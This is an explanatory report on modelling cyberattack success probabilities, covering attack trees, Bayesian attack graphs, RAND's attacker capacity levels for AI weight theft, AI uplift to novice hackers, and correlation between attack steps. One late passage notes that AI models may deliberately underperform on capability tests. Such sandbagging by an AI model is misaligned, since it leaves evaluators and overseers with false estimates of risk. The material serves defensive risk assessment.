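Some analysts work with techniques, or even finer steps, throughout. They usually use attack trees, in which AND and OR connect individual actions at the bottom, called leaves, to the goal at the top. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) traces the idea back to the fault trees that safety engineers draw for accidents, and credits Bruce Schneier with popularising attack trees in computer security in 1999.

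*How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an attack tree for Operation Wocao, a spying campaign by suspected China-based attackers against companies and governments in several countries. The attackers can get in by exploiting either of two flaws in JBoss, which is web server software, or by obtaining a valid login and then connecting through the victim's VPN, which gives staff remote access. AND joins the login and the connection, and OR joins the three routes. With invented chances of 50% and 40% for the flaws, 30% for getting a login and 80% for connecting with it, the login route succeeds 24% of the time. If the routes are independent, the attackers' chance of getting in is 1 − 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.76, or 77%.

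An attack tree takes a probability for each leaf and gives the probability of reaching the goal. The result measures success only if the leaf probabilities also measure success. The ransomware model is a simple attack tree, with nine leaves under one AND. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, calls the inputs to SaferAI's method "leaf-level probabilities".

Attack trees become awkward when one step makes several later steps possible. A stolen administrator password may help a gang reach the file server, the backups and the security software, so the same theft appears in three branches. An analyst who treats the three copies as independent is modelling three separate thefts. An attack graph shows the theft once, with arrows to each step it makes possible.

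A Bayesian attack graph also gives each point in the graph a table of probabilities, one for every combination of earlier achievements that affect it. A gang might reach the backup server 70% of the time with both an administrator password and control of the file server, 30% with only the password, 20% with only the file server, and 0% with neither. A table needs four entries for two earlier achievements and 32 for five. The analyst supplies the network's layout, its weaknesses and these tables, and the graph gives the chance that the attacker reaches each machine. The analyst can also update the result during an attack, for instance after an alert shows that the gang has taken the file server.

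The ransomware model is also formally a Bayesian network, but it is a single chain in which each step depends only on the one before. Murray and colleagues point out that it can give the chance that the whole attack succeeds but not, for example, the chance of success at one tactic given success at another.

In both kinds of diagram, analysts often fill gaps with published scores for software flaws. Nicoletti and colleagues mention earlier work that labels steps with CVSS or EPSS scores. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, and EPSS estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. Neither score measures the chance that a given attempt works. A flaw could have an EPSS score of 97% because criminals try to exploit it everywhere, even though most companies have patched it and attempts against them fail.

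### Counting techniques in MITRE's records

Nicoletti and colleagues wanted to compare whole campaigns without asking experts for hundreds of numbers. They took their inputs from ATT&CK itself, using the 23 campaigns against company networks in version 14. For each technique E and tactic A, they calculate:

p(E given A) = campaigns that used E for A / all recorded uses of any technique for A

In the paper's example, one campaign used technique E₁ for a tactic and another used both E₁ and E₂. That makes three recorded uses, so E₁ gets 2/3 and E₂ gets 1/3.

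These numbers are shares of recorded use that add up to 100% for each tactic. Ten equally popular techniques would get 10% each even if every one worked every time. The shares also depend on how finely MITRE divides its catalogue. When a campaign's record names a technique but none of its sub-techniques, Nicoletti and colleagues add one use to every sub-technique. If MITRE split a popular technique in its next release, each piece would get a smaller share even if attackers' behavior stayed the same. Nicoletti and colleagues say their method can't supply the success rates that ATT&CK lacks.

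Nicoletti and colleagues then automatically build three versions of an attack tree for each campaign. In the hard version, the attackers need every technique and sub-technique on record. In the easy version, they need only one per tactic. The default version requires every technique but only one of its recorded sub-techniques. At each OR, the researchers take the largest probability, so 50% and 40% give 50%. This is CHOICE for an attacker who always picks the best option. The researchers describe it as a worst case for the defender, but an attacker who could try both options would succeed 70% of the time if the techniques were independent.

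They report the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which they call the security index, because the products are tiny. A higher index means a less likely campaign. They also built two trees by hand for comparison, one for Wocao and one for Operation Dream Job, a spying campaign they attribute to the Lazarus Group.

| Version of the tree | Wocao | Dream Job |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24.51 | 26.48 |
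| Default | 184.02 | 128.96 |
| Built by hand | 207.61 | 180.29 |
| Hard | 317.45 | 192.10 |

Converted back to a probability, the easy index for Wocao is about 1 in 44 billion. The default index gives a probability with 79 zeros after the decimal point. Wocao took place, so neither figure can be its chance of success. Nicoletti and colleagues accept this and recommend the index only for ranking campaigns.

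The ranking of campaigns also depends on the version. Dream Job looks more likely to succeed than Wocao in three of the four versions and less likely in the easy one. Nicoletti and colleagues found that 50 of the 253 possible pairs among the 23 campaigns, about 20%, change order between the hard and easy versions. The choice between AND and OR therefore decides the order of these pairs, and ATT&CK can't settle that choice because it records which techniques attackers used but not which ones they needed.

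The index also rises with the number of recorded techniques. Under AND, each technique adds another fraction to the product, so a campaign that investigators described thoroughly looks harder than one with a thin report. Nicoletti and colleagues nonetheless conclude that attacks in the style of Dream Job are considerably more likely to succeed, and that a defender with a small budget should prepare for them first. Their data gives some guidance on which techniques a defender should expect to meet, but it doesn't support a claim about success.

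Nicoletti and colleagues built a tree by hand for Wocao. Counting gave a share of 0.14 for exploiting a public-facing application, which they replaced with the larger of the EPSS scores for the two JBoss flaws, 0.97 and 0.27. They also added experts' estimates for guessing a password by brute force (0.35) and for a user typing in a master password (0.85). The result multiplies shares of use, a forecast that someone will exploit a flaw, and guesses about success, so it isn't clear what the product measures. The two indices for trees built by hand do fall between the easy and hard ones, but Nicoletti and colleagues expect that of any tree that follows the same records, so it is weak evidence that the method works.

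### Scoring each step for success

In the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, Bryant proposes estimating the chance that an attack on a weapon system works once an adversary has decided to try it. He leaves the chance of an attempt to intelligence analysts. His example is an attack tree for an imaginary military drone. He fills in the leaves from historical or design data where possible, then from simple statistical models, and only as a last resort from an expert's direct judgement.

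Bryant's use of historical data shows how easily an estimate of attack success can end up measuring something else. One leaf is the chance that a drone operator is working for the adversary. Bryant starts from a study that found 83 confirmed cases of insiders leaking information between 1985 and 2017, in a military and civilian workforce that shrank from about 3.1 million to 2.1 million. That is roughly one case per million people per year. He assumes that nine out of ten spies escape detection, which raises the rate to one in 100,000, and multiplies by 200 operators to get 0.002. This measures how common such insiders are. Estimating an adversary's chance of success when it tries to recruit an operator would require the share of such approaches that work, and the court cases don't show how many failed.

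For leaves without data, Bryant has experts rate a set of standard cases and fits a linear formula to their answers. One of his models covers an attacker who already controls one of the drone's components and tries to attack another. It uses the attacker's goal (five options), the robustness of the component (three) and the quality of the engineering process behind it (three), so experts answer 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 questions. He abandoned an earlier version with more factors because it needed 720 questions, which was impractical. For writing malicious data to an average component, the model gives 0.30. Analysts can reuse the formula for other components instead of questioning experts about each one.

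The rest comes from direct judgement, such as a 7% chance of taking over the drone's ground station through SIPR, the US military's network for secret information. Bryant prefers a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, such as 1% to 15%, and runs a simulation to carry the ranges up the tree. He multiplies the probabilities of leaves joined by AND, so a 0.01 chance of controlling a component and a 0.45 chance of then sending a false navigation message give 0.0045. For leaves joined by OR, he assumes independence, although a well-run ground station would probably resist several of the attacks on it at once.

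Bryant also keeps a branch that he believes can't succeed. The drone accepts only encrypted commands, so he gives forcing it into unencrypted mode a 0% chance of success, but he keeps it in the tree so that testers will still check it. This is a sensible way to avoid overlooking an alternative. If tests showed a 5% chance, the analyst would only have to change one number.

To decide where to spend money or testing time, Bryant calculates the percentage change in the total when one leaf changes by 1%. For the OR of A (50%) and B (40%), a 1% relative increase in A raises the total by about 0.43%, and the same increase in B raises it by 0.29%. In a plain product like the ransomware model, a 1% increase in any step raises the total by exactly 1%. The measure can therefore rank steps in a tree with alternatives, but it can't help choose among the nine tactics, because that choice depends on how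 far each value could plausibly move.

The tree outputs a probability, so testers can attack the finished system and compare the results with the predictions. One test would show little, but a series could show whether the estimates were consistently too high or too low. Bryant leaves that testing on real systems to future work.

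## Setting the attacker: RAND's five levels of operational capacity

A step probability is meaningful only once the analyst has specified the attacker. If an analyst asks for the chance that "an attacker" gains administrator rights, one expert may picture a hobbyist and another a military hacking unit, and their answers can differ widely without either being wrong. An expert can also switch attackers partway through. Suppose a skilled gang succeeds 80% of the time at each of two steps and a hobbyist 20%. The gang completes both steps 64% of the time and the hobbyist 4%. An expert who pictures the gang at the first step and the hobbyist at the second gets 16%, which is wrong for both. Naming one attacker for every step prevents this and removes the correlation between steps that comes from differences in skill.

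### The five levels

RAND (2024) developed its scale for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on the theft of an AI model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. The levels can also be used for other attacks, because RAND defined them by the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Level | Typical operation | Staff | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
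| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional experience | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) |
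| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state help such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades, state help |

The figures are rough ceilings, and RAND treats the levels as thresholds on a continuum. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so a group that spends $50,000 on an attack and one that spends $900,000 can both be at OC3. The budget also leaves out what the attackers already own. RAND's example is an exploit for the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that keeps a stock of such exploits pays far less to use one again.

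Older scales mostly rely on adjectives. The one in SP 800-30, the 2012 risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs from very low to very high and defines an attacker of moderate capability as one with moderate resources, expertise and opportunities. Two analysts could agree on that label while one has three people in mind and the other thirty. RAND's numbers reduce this ambiguity. But RAND combines funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access into a single level, which can't describe a well-funded attacker with little skill or a highly skilled one with no money.

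### What RAND asked its experts to rate

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to reach the weights or get closer to them. They fall into nine categories, from running unauthorised code to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND drew on ATT&CK but didn't organise the list by it, partly to spare readers outside the security industry the extra terms. Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 at each level, and each score stands for a band of probability. These are some of the RAND ratings, with the scores converted into their bands:

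| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Expanding access, for example by escalating privileges | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding and exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the vendor | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
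| Bribing or persuading staff | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Getting an agent hired by the victim | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

The attacker's level matters much more for some vectors than for others. Even an amateur has a fair chance of exploiting unpatched software, but only a state is likely to get an agent hired by the target.

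The victim in these ratings is an average technology company with only the security measures that are available everywhere. If a vector targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the company has that defence too. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attackers closer to the weights, even if they need other vectors to steal them. The experts also had to consider whether the attackers could carry out any attacks that must come first, and whether they would go ahead given the cost and risk. Even OC5 has only a 20–40% chance of success by military takeover, presumably because states would be reluctant to try it.

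RAND's ratings are unsuitable as step probabilities because each one already includes the chance of getting through the earlier steps. Suppose a gang gets into a network 70% of the time and, once inside, gains administrator rights 90% of the time. A RAND-style rating for gaining those rights would be 63%. An analyst who multiplied that by 70% would count the break-in twice and get 44%.

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security staff, industry specialists and employees of leading AI companies. The experts first estimated feasibility, then commented on draft scores and later discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Each published score is RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred, after discarding claims that known cases contradicted. An unchallenged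 score may therefore mean that experts agreed with it or that few of them looked at it.

RAND's experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about digital attacks than about bribery, break-ins and attacks through suppliers. The ratings are therefore better supported for a ransomware gang than for the spies in SaferAI's scenario 9. RAND also thinks the scores may be too low, particularly for states, because many of its national security experts said most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

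### Many routes, few steps

Vectors are largely alternative routes, while the tactics in SaferAI's models are successive steps. The ransomware gang must complete all nine tactics, but a thief who has tricked an employee into giving up a password may not need to bribe anyone. If an attacker could try 38 independent routes with a 5% chance each, the OR rule gives:

1 − 0.95³⁸ = 0.86

At least one route would work about 86% of the time. If the attacker instead had to complete 38 successive steps, each with a 95% chance of success, they would complete all of them 14% of the time.

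RAND's lowest band, 0% to 20%, is too wide for estimating an attacker's chance of getting in through at least one of many vectors. RAND describes vectors in this band as likely infeasible, which is reasonable for one vector at a time. But across 38 independent vectors, a 0.1% chance of success on each gives a 4% chance overall, a 1% chance gives 32%, and a 20% chance makes success practically certain. Amateurs are in the lowest band for 28 of the 38 vectors, so we can't tell from the ratings how likely an amateur is to get in through at least one vector.

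No real attacker tries everything, and a failed attempt may alert the victim. Some vectors also depend on others, since a thief needs some access before escalating privileges. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that a real campaign typically chains several vectors. To use the list in a tactic-level model, an analyst would first have to sort it, for instance by treating tricked staff and unpatched software as alternatives under Initial Access and privilege escalation as a later step.

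### Matching defences to attackers

RAND used the ratings to design five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to protect against the operational capacity with the same number. Its starting rule places defences against a vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. RAND says an SL3 system should "likely thwart" OC3 operations but gives no percentage. The ratings all assume a victim at SL1, so they don't show how much a gang's chances fall against a better-defended company.

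The 2026 report applies the same five capacities to the theft of techniques and know-how behind advances in AI. Weights are files that can take up terabytes, but a thief may learn a valuable technique from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a separate set of five insight security levels. The third adds divided networks and monitoring of employees' behaviour, and the fifth may require staff to live on site. A company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. Because a company may not have a single level of defence, the analyst has to set the level according to what the attacker wants.

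The new list has 44 vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 as carried over and six as new, such as drawing secrets out of an employee in casual conversation. The lists don't match that neatly, since password cracking had its own entry in 2024 but not in 2026, and seduction has an entry that the team doesn't mark as new. The four categories of digital attack shrank from 15 entries to 10, while the category for eavesdropping and surveillance grew from three to nine. The number of routes evidently depends on what the thief is after and on how the analysts divide them. If each route independently had a 5% chance of success, using 44 routes would raise the overall chance from 86% to 90% without any attacker becoming stronger.

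The 2026 ratings also have a different basis. Twenty experts took part in the workshop exercise. The team reports that they judged each vector feasible or not, and that it then converted their answers to a five-point scale. The scores therefore measure agreement among the experts more than the likelihood that an attack succeeds. If every expert thought an attack worked three times in ten and called that feasible, the attack would presumably get the top score, while the 2024 bands would put it at 2.

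Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that attacks through software suppliers are feasible even for OC1. In the 2024 bands, OC1 had at most a 20% chance of attacking through code the victim reuses. The change could be real or come from the new method. The team refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing up sensitive information, so the 2024 bands are still more usable.

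### An operation or an actor

RAND's levels describe operations, and one group can run operations at several levels. RAND puts a capable hacking group's low-priority attacks at OC2, and completely untargeted attacks by experienced hackers at OC1. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this but apply the scale to actors, defining an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 at most.

In the ransomware model, if the gang's $1 million has to cover all 200 of its attempts in a year, each attempt gets about $5,000 and two and a half weeks of one person's time. By RAND's definitions, that is closer to an OC2 operation than to one in which ten professionals spend months on a single victim. But the gang still brings an OC3 group's experience and infrastructure to every attempt, so it probably falls between OC2 and OC3.

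Whether the gang is OC2 or OC3 hardly matters at Initial Access, because RAND gives both levels a 60–80% chance of exploiting a flaw that has a patch. The model uses 60%, the bottom of that range. The level matters more once the gang is inside, because RAND gives OC2 a 40–60% chance of expanding access and OC3 over 80%. The model's 70% for Privilege Escalation is between the two. Changing it to 50% would lower the success rate of the whole attack from 6.4% to 4.6%, and changing it to 90% would raise it to 8.2%. These comparisons are loose, since RAND's victim and its definition of success both differ from SaferAI's.

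The same problem arises with state attackers. RAND estimates that the top countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and reserves OC5 for the handful of operations they care about most. If such a country treats the aerospace contractor in scenario 9 as a routine target, the attack is an OC4 operation, and its chance of reaching a network with no outside connection drops from 60–80% to 20–40%. An analyst needs to state how much effort the attacker will put into this victim as well as who the attacker is.

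### Different attackers at the same level

OC3 is the most mixed level, covering criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them together because defending against them takes a similar investment. Its rating for each attack vector reflects whichever attacker is best at it, so the 40–60% for direct physical access to sensitive systems may describe an employee, while the 60–80% for zero-days may describe a criminal gang.

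Combining ratings from different rows can therefore produce an attacker who doesn't exist. Suppose an attack needs both physical access and a new exploit. An employee has a 50% chance of getting physical access and a 5% chance of getting the exploit, while a gang's chances are 5% and 70%. The employee succeeds 2.5% of the time and the gang 3.5%, but multiplying the best figure for each step gives 35%. SaferAI avoids this by describing one particular gang and estimating every step for it.

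Attackers can also buy what they lack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day. An OC1 budget can't buy the cheapest, and an OC3 budget can buy many but not the most expensive. Setting a budget for each level accounts for these purchases, but not for help that attackers pay for out of their takings, as the ransomware gang does with its software.

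Attackers can also buy access. RAND's outside attackers start with none, but in SaferAI's scenario 3, OC2 criminals steal logins to sell them. If the ransomware gang began each attempt with a working login from such a seller, its chance of success at Initial Access would be 100%. Its overall chance of success would rise to 10.7% if nothing else changed, and the gang would still be at OC3.

### When AI does part of the work

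RAND defines each level by comparison with a number of human professionals, but AI can change how much one person achieves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to hacking challenges that RAND had earlier given to people with chatbots from August 2025. Those participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges, though some had a security background.

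The team then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's AI models write and run code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, and solving them all cost less than $20, a fiftieth of the OC1 budget. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that the challenges had no defenders watching for intruders. The results are therefore mainly evidence about finding and exploiting flaws. They are weak evidence about staying hidden in a company that monitors its alerts, and no evidence about bribing staff. A hobbyist with such a tool might match an OC3 gang on some vectors and remain an amateur on others, so a single level can't describe their abilities.

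Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. RAND's 2024 rating for amateurs on this vector, 40–60%, may already be too low. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change quickly, including social engineering and password cracking, but did not include exploiting unpatched software.

An analyst can represent AI help by moving the attacker up a level, or by keeping the level and raising the success probabilities. Doing both counts the same help twice. Suppose AI raises a hobbyist's chance of success at some step from 20% to 50%, the same chance an OC2 attacker has without AI. An analyst who reclassifies the hobbyist as OC2 and then adds 30 points for AI gets 80% instead of 50%.

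Murray and colleagues keep the level fixed, so their estimates with and without AI refer to the same attackers. The comparison is valid only if the level describes the attackers' own skills and money. RAND's wording could also be read to include AI tools, so that a hobbyist whose tools do the work of ten professionals is running an OC3 operation.

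## Why the steps are not independent

The steps of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, because the same gang uses the same tools against the same company throughout. Because of this dependence, an analyst can estimate each step's chance of success accurately, multiply the estimates, and still be far from the true chance that the whole attack succeeds.

### Two kinds of attacker

Suppose 2,000 attackers each attempt a three-step attack. Half are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time. The other half are beginners and succeed 30% of the time. An analyst who measures each step across all 2,000 attackers finds a 60% success rate. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated success rate of 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60, or 21.6%, for the whole attack. The table shows the actual results.

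| | Skilled | Beginners | All | Share of those who tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | |
| Pass step 1 | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Pass step 2 | 810 | 90 | 900 | 75% |
| Pass step 3 | 729 | 27 | 756 | 84% |

The true figure is 756 out of 2,000, or 37.8%. The steps don't get any easier, but beginners drop out faster, so skilled attackers make up 50% of those who try step 1, 75% at step 2 and 90% at step 3. The correct step probabilities are therefore 0.60, 0.75 and 0.84, and their product is 0.378.

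Multiplying the step probabilities works again if the analyst holds the attacker's skill constant. The skilled attackers complete all three steps 0.90³ = 72.9% of the time and the beginners 0.30³ = 2.7% of the time, for an average of 37.8%. Within each group, success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next, because skill was the only link between the steps.

Choosing one of RAND's levels accounts for much of the variation in attackers' ability, but each level still covers a range. If half of the gangs at one level succeed 70% of the time at each step and the other half 50%, the true success rate over three steps is 23.4%. Multiplying the 60% average gives 21.6%, which is a small error. Over the nine steps of the ransomware model, the true rate is 2.1%, but multiplying the average gives 1.0%.

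### The previous tactic or everything so far

Murray and colleagues start from the correct rule, in which the probability for each tactic assumes success at all the earlier ones. They then argue that, because one failed tactic ends the attack, it is enough to condition on the tactic just before. So they ask experts for

P(sᵢ given sᵢ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ is success at tactic i and B is the AI model's benchmark score, or the baseline without useful AI.

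"Given success at the previous tactic" can mean success at every step so far or, taken literally, success at the previous step alone. The literal reading includes attackers who would have failed step 1. For example, 2,000 attackers in a training exercise might all try every step, with the organisers giving access to anyone who failed to get it. If 1,200 succeed at step 2 and 900 of those also succeed at step 3, the literal success rate for step 3 is 75%. The estimate for the whole attack is then 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 33.8%, about a tenth too low. Real data can have the same flaw, for example if a study of gangs that gained administrator rights includes some that bought their initial access.

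The phrase can also mean that the attacker has already passed both earlier steps. Only 900 attackers have, and 756 of them, or 84%, pass step 3. Using 84% for step 3 gives exactly the right total.

The argument about failed tactics supports only the meaning "has got this far". A full table for the ninth tactic in the ransomware model would need 256 probabilities, one for each pattern of success and failure at the eight earlier tactics. Any failure ends the attack, so the only relevant probability is the one that assumes success at all eight. With nine steps and the same two kinds of attacker, the true probability that the attack succeeds is 19.4%, while the literal reading gives 6.0% and multiplying the averages gives 1.0%.

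Conditioning only on the latest step treats an attack as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes Markov chains as one of the two typical ways to link the stages of a process. They work when the state includes everything that affects what comes next. In the example, the state must include whether the attacker is skilled, as well as whether they have passed step 2.

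### What to tell the expert

An expert needs to know every step the attacker has already passed. For Lateral Movement in the ransomware model, a suitable question would be: "When an OC3 gang has broken into a company of this kind, run its own code, gained administrator rights and found the important servers, how often does it go on to reach the other machines it needs?" It also helps to tell the expert that gangs that get this far are probably better than average, and their victims worse defended. Otherwise the expert may picture a typical gang attacking a typical company.

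SaferAI's prompt for its simulated experts makes that mistake easy. According to the prompt, which Murray and colleagues print in the companion paper, success varies with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and the experts should estimate the average over all these attempts. For the two kinds of attacker above, an expert who followed this literally would answer 60% at every step. The prompt does have a space for assumptions about each step, where a condition could go, and the paper describes its estimates as conditional on success at the previous steps. But at least one baseline value, the 90% for Command and Control, seems to have been estimated without that condition.

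### What still links the steps at a fixed level

Even when every attacker is an OC3 gang, several shared causes remain. (An expert who is too optimistic about every step is a different matter, since that is an error of judgement and not a link between events.)

The true chance of completing both steps is higher than the product of the averages because defences vary between companies, and a company that patches slowly probably also reads few of its alerts. Suppose that at half of the companies the gang gets in 80% of the time and then spreads 80% of the time, while at the other half the figures are 40% and 50%. The averages are 60% and 65%, the same as in the ransomware model, and their product is 39%. The gang completes both steps 42% of the time, because its chance of spreading once it is in is 70%. Using 70% for Lateral Movement would raise the model's total from 6.4% to 6.9%. For alternative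 techniques joined by OR, the same variation in defences lowers the total.

Reused tools also make the chance of passing every step higher than the product of the separate chances. If a gang's malware gets past the antivirus software on one machine, it will probably get past the same software on the next ten. In the extreme case, three steps depend entirely on one program that works at half of all companies, so the chance of passing all three is 50%, while multiplying gives 12.5%. A stolen administrator password has the same effect when several steps rely on it.

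Detection can make an attack less likely to succeed than the product of the average success rates for each step. An alert at one step may end the attack several steps later, as might have happened in the AvosLocker case. Suppose half of the gangs use a noisy exploit that gets them in 90% of the time, but then spread only 40% of the time because the defenders are looking for them. The other half use a quiet exploit that gets them in 50% of the time, and then spread 80% of the time. The average success rates are 70% and 60%, which multiply to 42%, but only 38% of attempts complete both steps, because most of the gangs that get in used the noisy exploit and are less likely to spread.

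Estimates that ignore detection, such as those from tests without defenders, are also too high. If each of the nine steps in the ransomware model carried a further 5% chance that the company notices the gang and expels it, the overall chance of success would fall from 6.4% to 4.0%. Counting one detection against several steps makes the product too low.

AI capability makes overall success more likely than it would be if the steps were independent, because a model that is good at one step is probably good at others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of writing malware and evading detection. Murray and colleagues account for this by asking about every step at the same benchmark score, which works like fixing the attacker's skill. The steps are still linked if attackers use different models or if the scores are wrong. The companion paper warns that tests may understate what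 a model can do, because testers didn't draw out its full ability or because the model deliberately underperformed. This error would make the estimates too low in all nine scenarios.

Access to AI also affects all the steps together. Suppose AI raises a gang's chance at each of three steps from 60% to 80%, and half of the gangs can get round the safeguards against criminal use. The gangs with access succeed 51.2% of the time and the others 21.6%, which averages 36.4%. Multiplying the average step probability of 70% across the three steps gives 34.3%, which is too low. Murray and colleagues suggest that later models could include access as a single multiplying factor, which avoids that error, but the factor should apply only to the uplift. Multiplying the whole 51.2% by one half gives 25.6%, because it assumes that gangs without AI never succeed.

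The same problem affects the other parts of the risk estimate. The companion paper acknowledges that more gangs would probably attack if attacks succeeded more often, and that SaferAI's models don't account for this. In the ransomware model, 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year and succeed 6.4% of the time, which gives 128 successes. Suppose instead that there is an equal chance of having 5 gangs that succeed 3.2% of the time or 15 gangs that succeed 9.6% of the time, with each gang still making 200 attempts. The averages are still 10 gangs and 6.4%, but the expected number of successes is 160.

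### Trying again

A gang that fails at a step can often try again. The 50% for Execution in the ransomware model partly reflects this, since a gang can switch methods if its first one fails. The estimate should therefore be the chance of succeeding eventually, and an expert who imagines a single try will give too low a number.

Treating the tries as independent raises the estimate too much. In the two-attacker example, 1,200 of the 2,000 attackers pass step 1 on the first try. Of the 800 who fail, 700 are beginners, and only 300 of the 800 succeed on a second try. So 75% pass within two tries, where independence would give 84%. Failed tries may also alert the defenders. If one failure in five ends the attack, the 75% falls to 72%.

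Repeated use of one tactic raises a question of order. Suppose a gang must move to an administrator's machine (80%), gain higher rights there (50%), and then use those rights to move to the file server (90%). The attack succeeds 36% of the time. With one number for Privilege Escalation and one for Lateral Movement, an analyst can reach that total in two ways:

- 50% for gaining the rights after the first move, and 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% for the two moves
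- 40% for gaining the rights at all, including the chance of failing the first move, and 90% for completing both moves given that the gang has the rights

Each pair multiplies to 36%, but an expert who mixes them gets 45% from 50% and 90%, or 29% from 40% and 72%. Murray and colleagues correctly point out that the tactics in their product needn't follow the order of the attack, but using a different order makes the condition harder to picture when a tactic comes up both before and after another one.

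Links between whole attempts matter less for yearly damage. If the average chance of success is 6.4%, 2,000 attempts produce 128 successes on average, however closely they are linked. The links do change the chance of at least one success, which matters for rare attacks by states. Ten attempts that each have a 10% chance produce one success on average. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65% if they are independent, but 10% if they all rely on the same undiscovered flaw, because then either all ten work or none does.

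### What it costs to model the links

The most direct remedy is to add the shared cause to the model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), from the same SaferAI project, gives the example of a Bayesian network in which the risk of an attack depends on the AI model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability. Adding causes requires more estimates. A model with nine step probabilities needs eighteen if it divides companies into well and badly defended, plus the share of companies that are well defended. With three such yes-or-no causes it needs 72, plus the share of attempts in each of the eight combinations.

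*Quantification of Cyber Risk for Actuaries* (Tatar, Keskin and colleagues, 2020) uses a Bayesian attack graph to calculate the likelihood of an attack on a single organisation. The method needs detailed information about the flaws in every machine on the graph, which an insurer could perhaps get from one client. Modelling defenders who respond during the attack would require still more inputs, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes such modelling as feasible but expensive.

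Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. If each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But a flood or a maintenance mistake can disable both. The simplest common-cause failure model assumes that a fixed share of each pump's failures, called beta, affects both pumps. With a beta of 10%, both fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent.

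Layers of security resemble backup pumps, because the attacker succeeds only if every layer fails. In the three-step example, a beta of 10% raises the total only from 21.6% to 23.8%. The effect is much larger when each step is hard. If an attacker gets past each of two layers 1% of the time, the same beta raises the chance of getting past both from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Engineers can estimate beta from failure records at many plants, but there are no comparable public records of which attack steps succeed or fail together.

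A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one, with a chosen strength of dependence. The analyst doesn't need to know what causes the dependence. The choice of strength matters a great deal, because the separate probabilities alone don't determine the chance of passing every step. If the nine values in the ransomware model were averages over all attempts, the chance of passing all nine steps could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, the lowest of the nine values.

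A common way to model the dependence between steps is the Gaussian copula, which gives each attempt a hidden score at every step. The attempt passes a step if its score there is high enough, and the analyst chooses how strongly the scores correlate. If each of three steps has a 60% chance of success, the chance of passing all three is 21.6% with a correlation of 0, about 27% with 0.2, about 35% with 0.5, and 60% with 1.

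The companion paper explains copulas but leaves them out of the cyber models for simplicity. It also proposes adding shared causes, such as attacker skill, to the network, but the only shared cause that Murray and colleagues describe in the cyber models is the benchmark score. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which several SaferAI researchers co-wrote, gives a fuller argument against modelling correlations. Five quantities form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities form 45. Each correlation is another number to estimate, and uncertainty about these numbers can cancel the benefit of including them.

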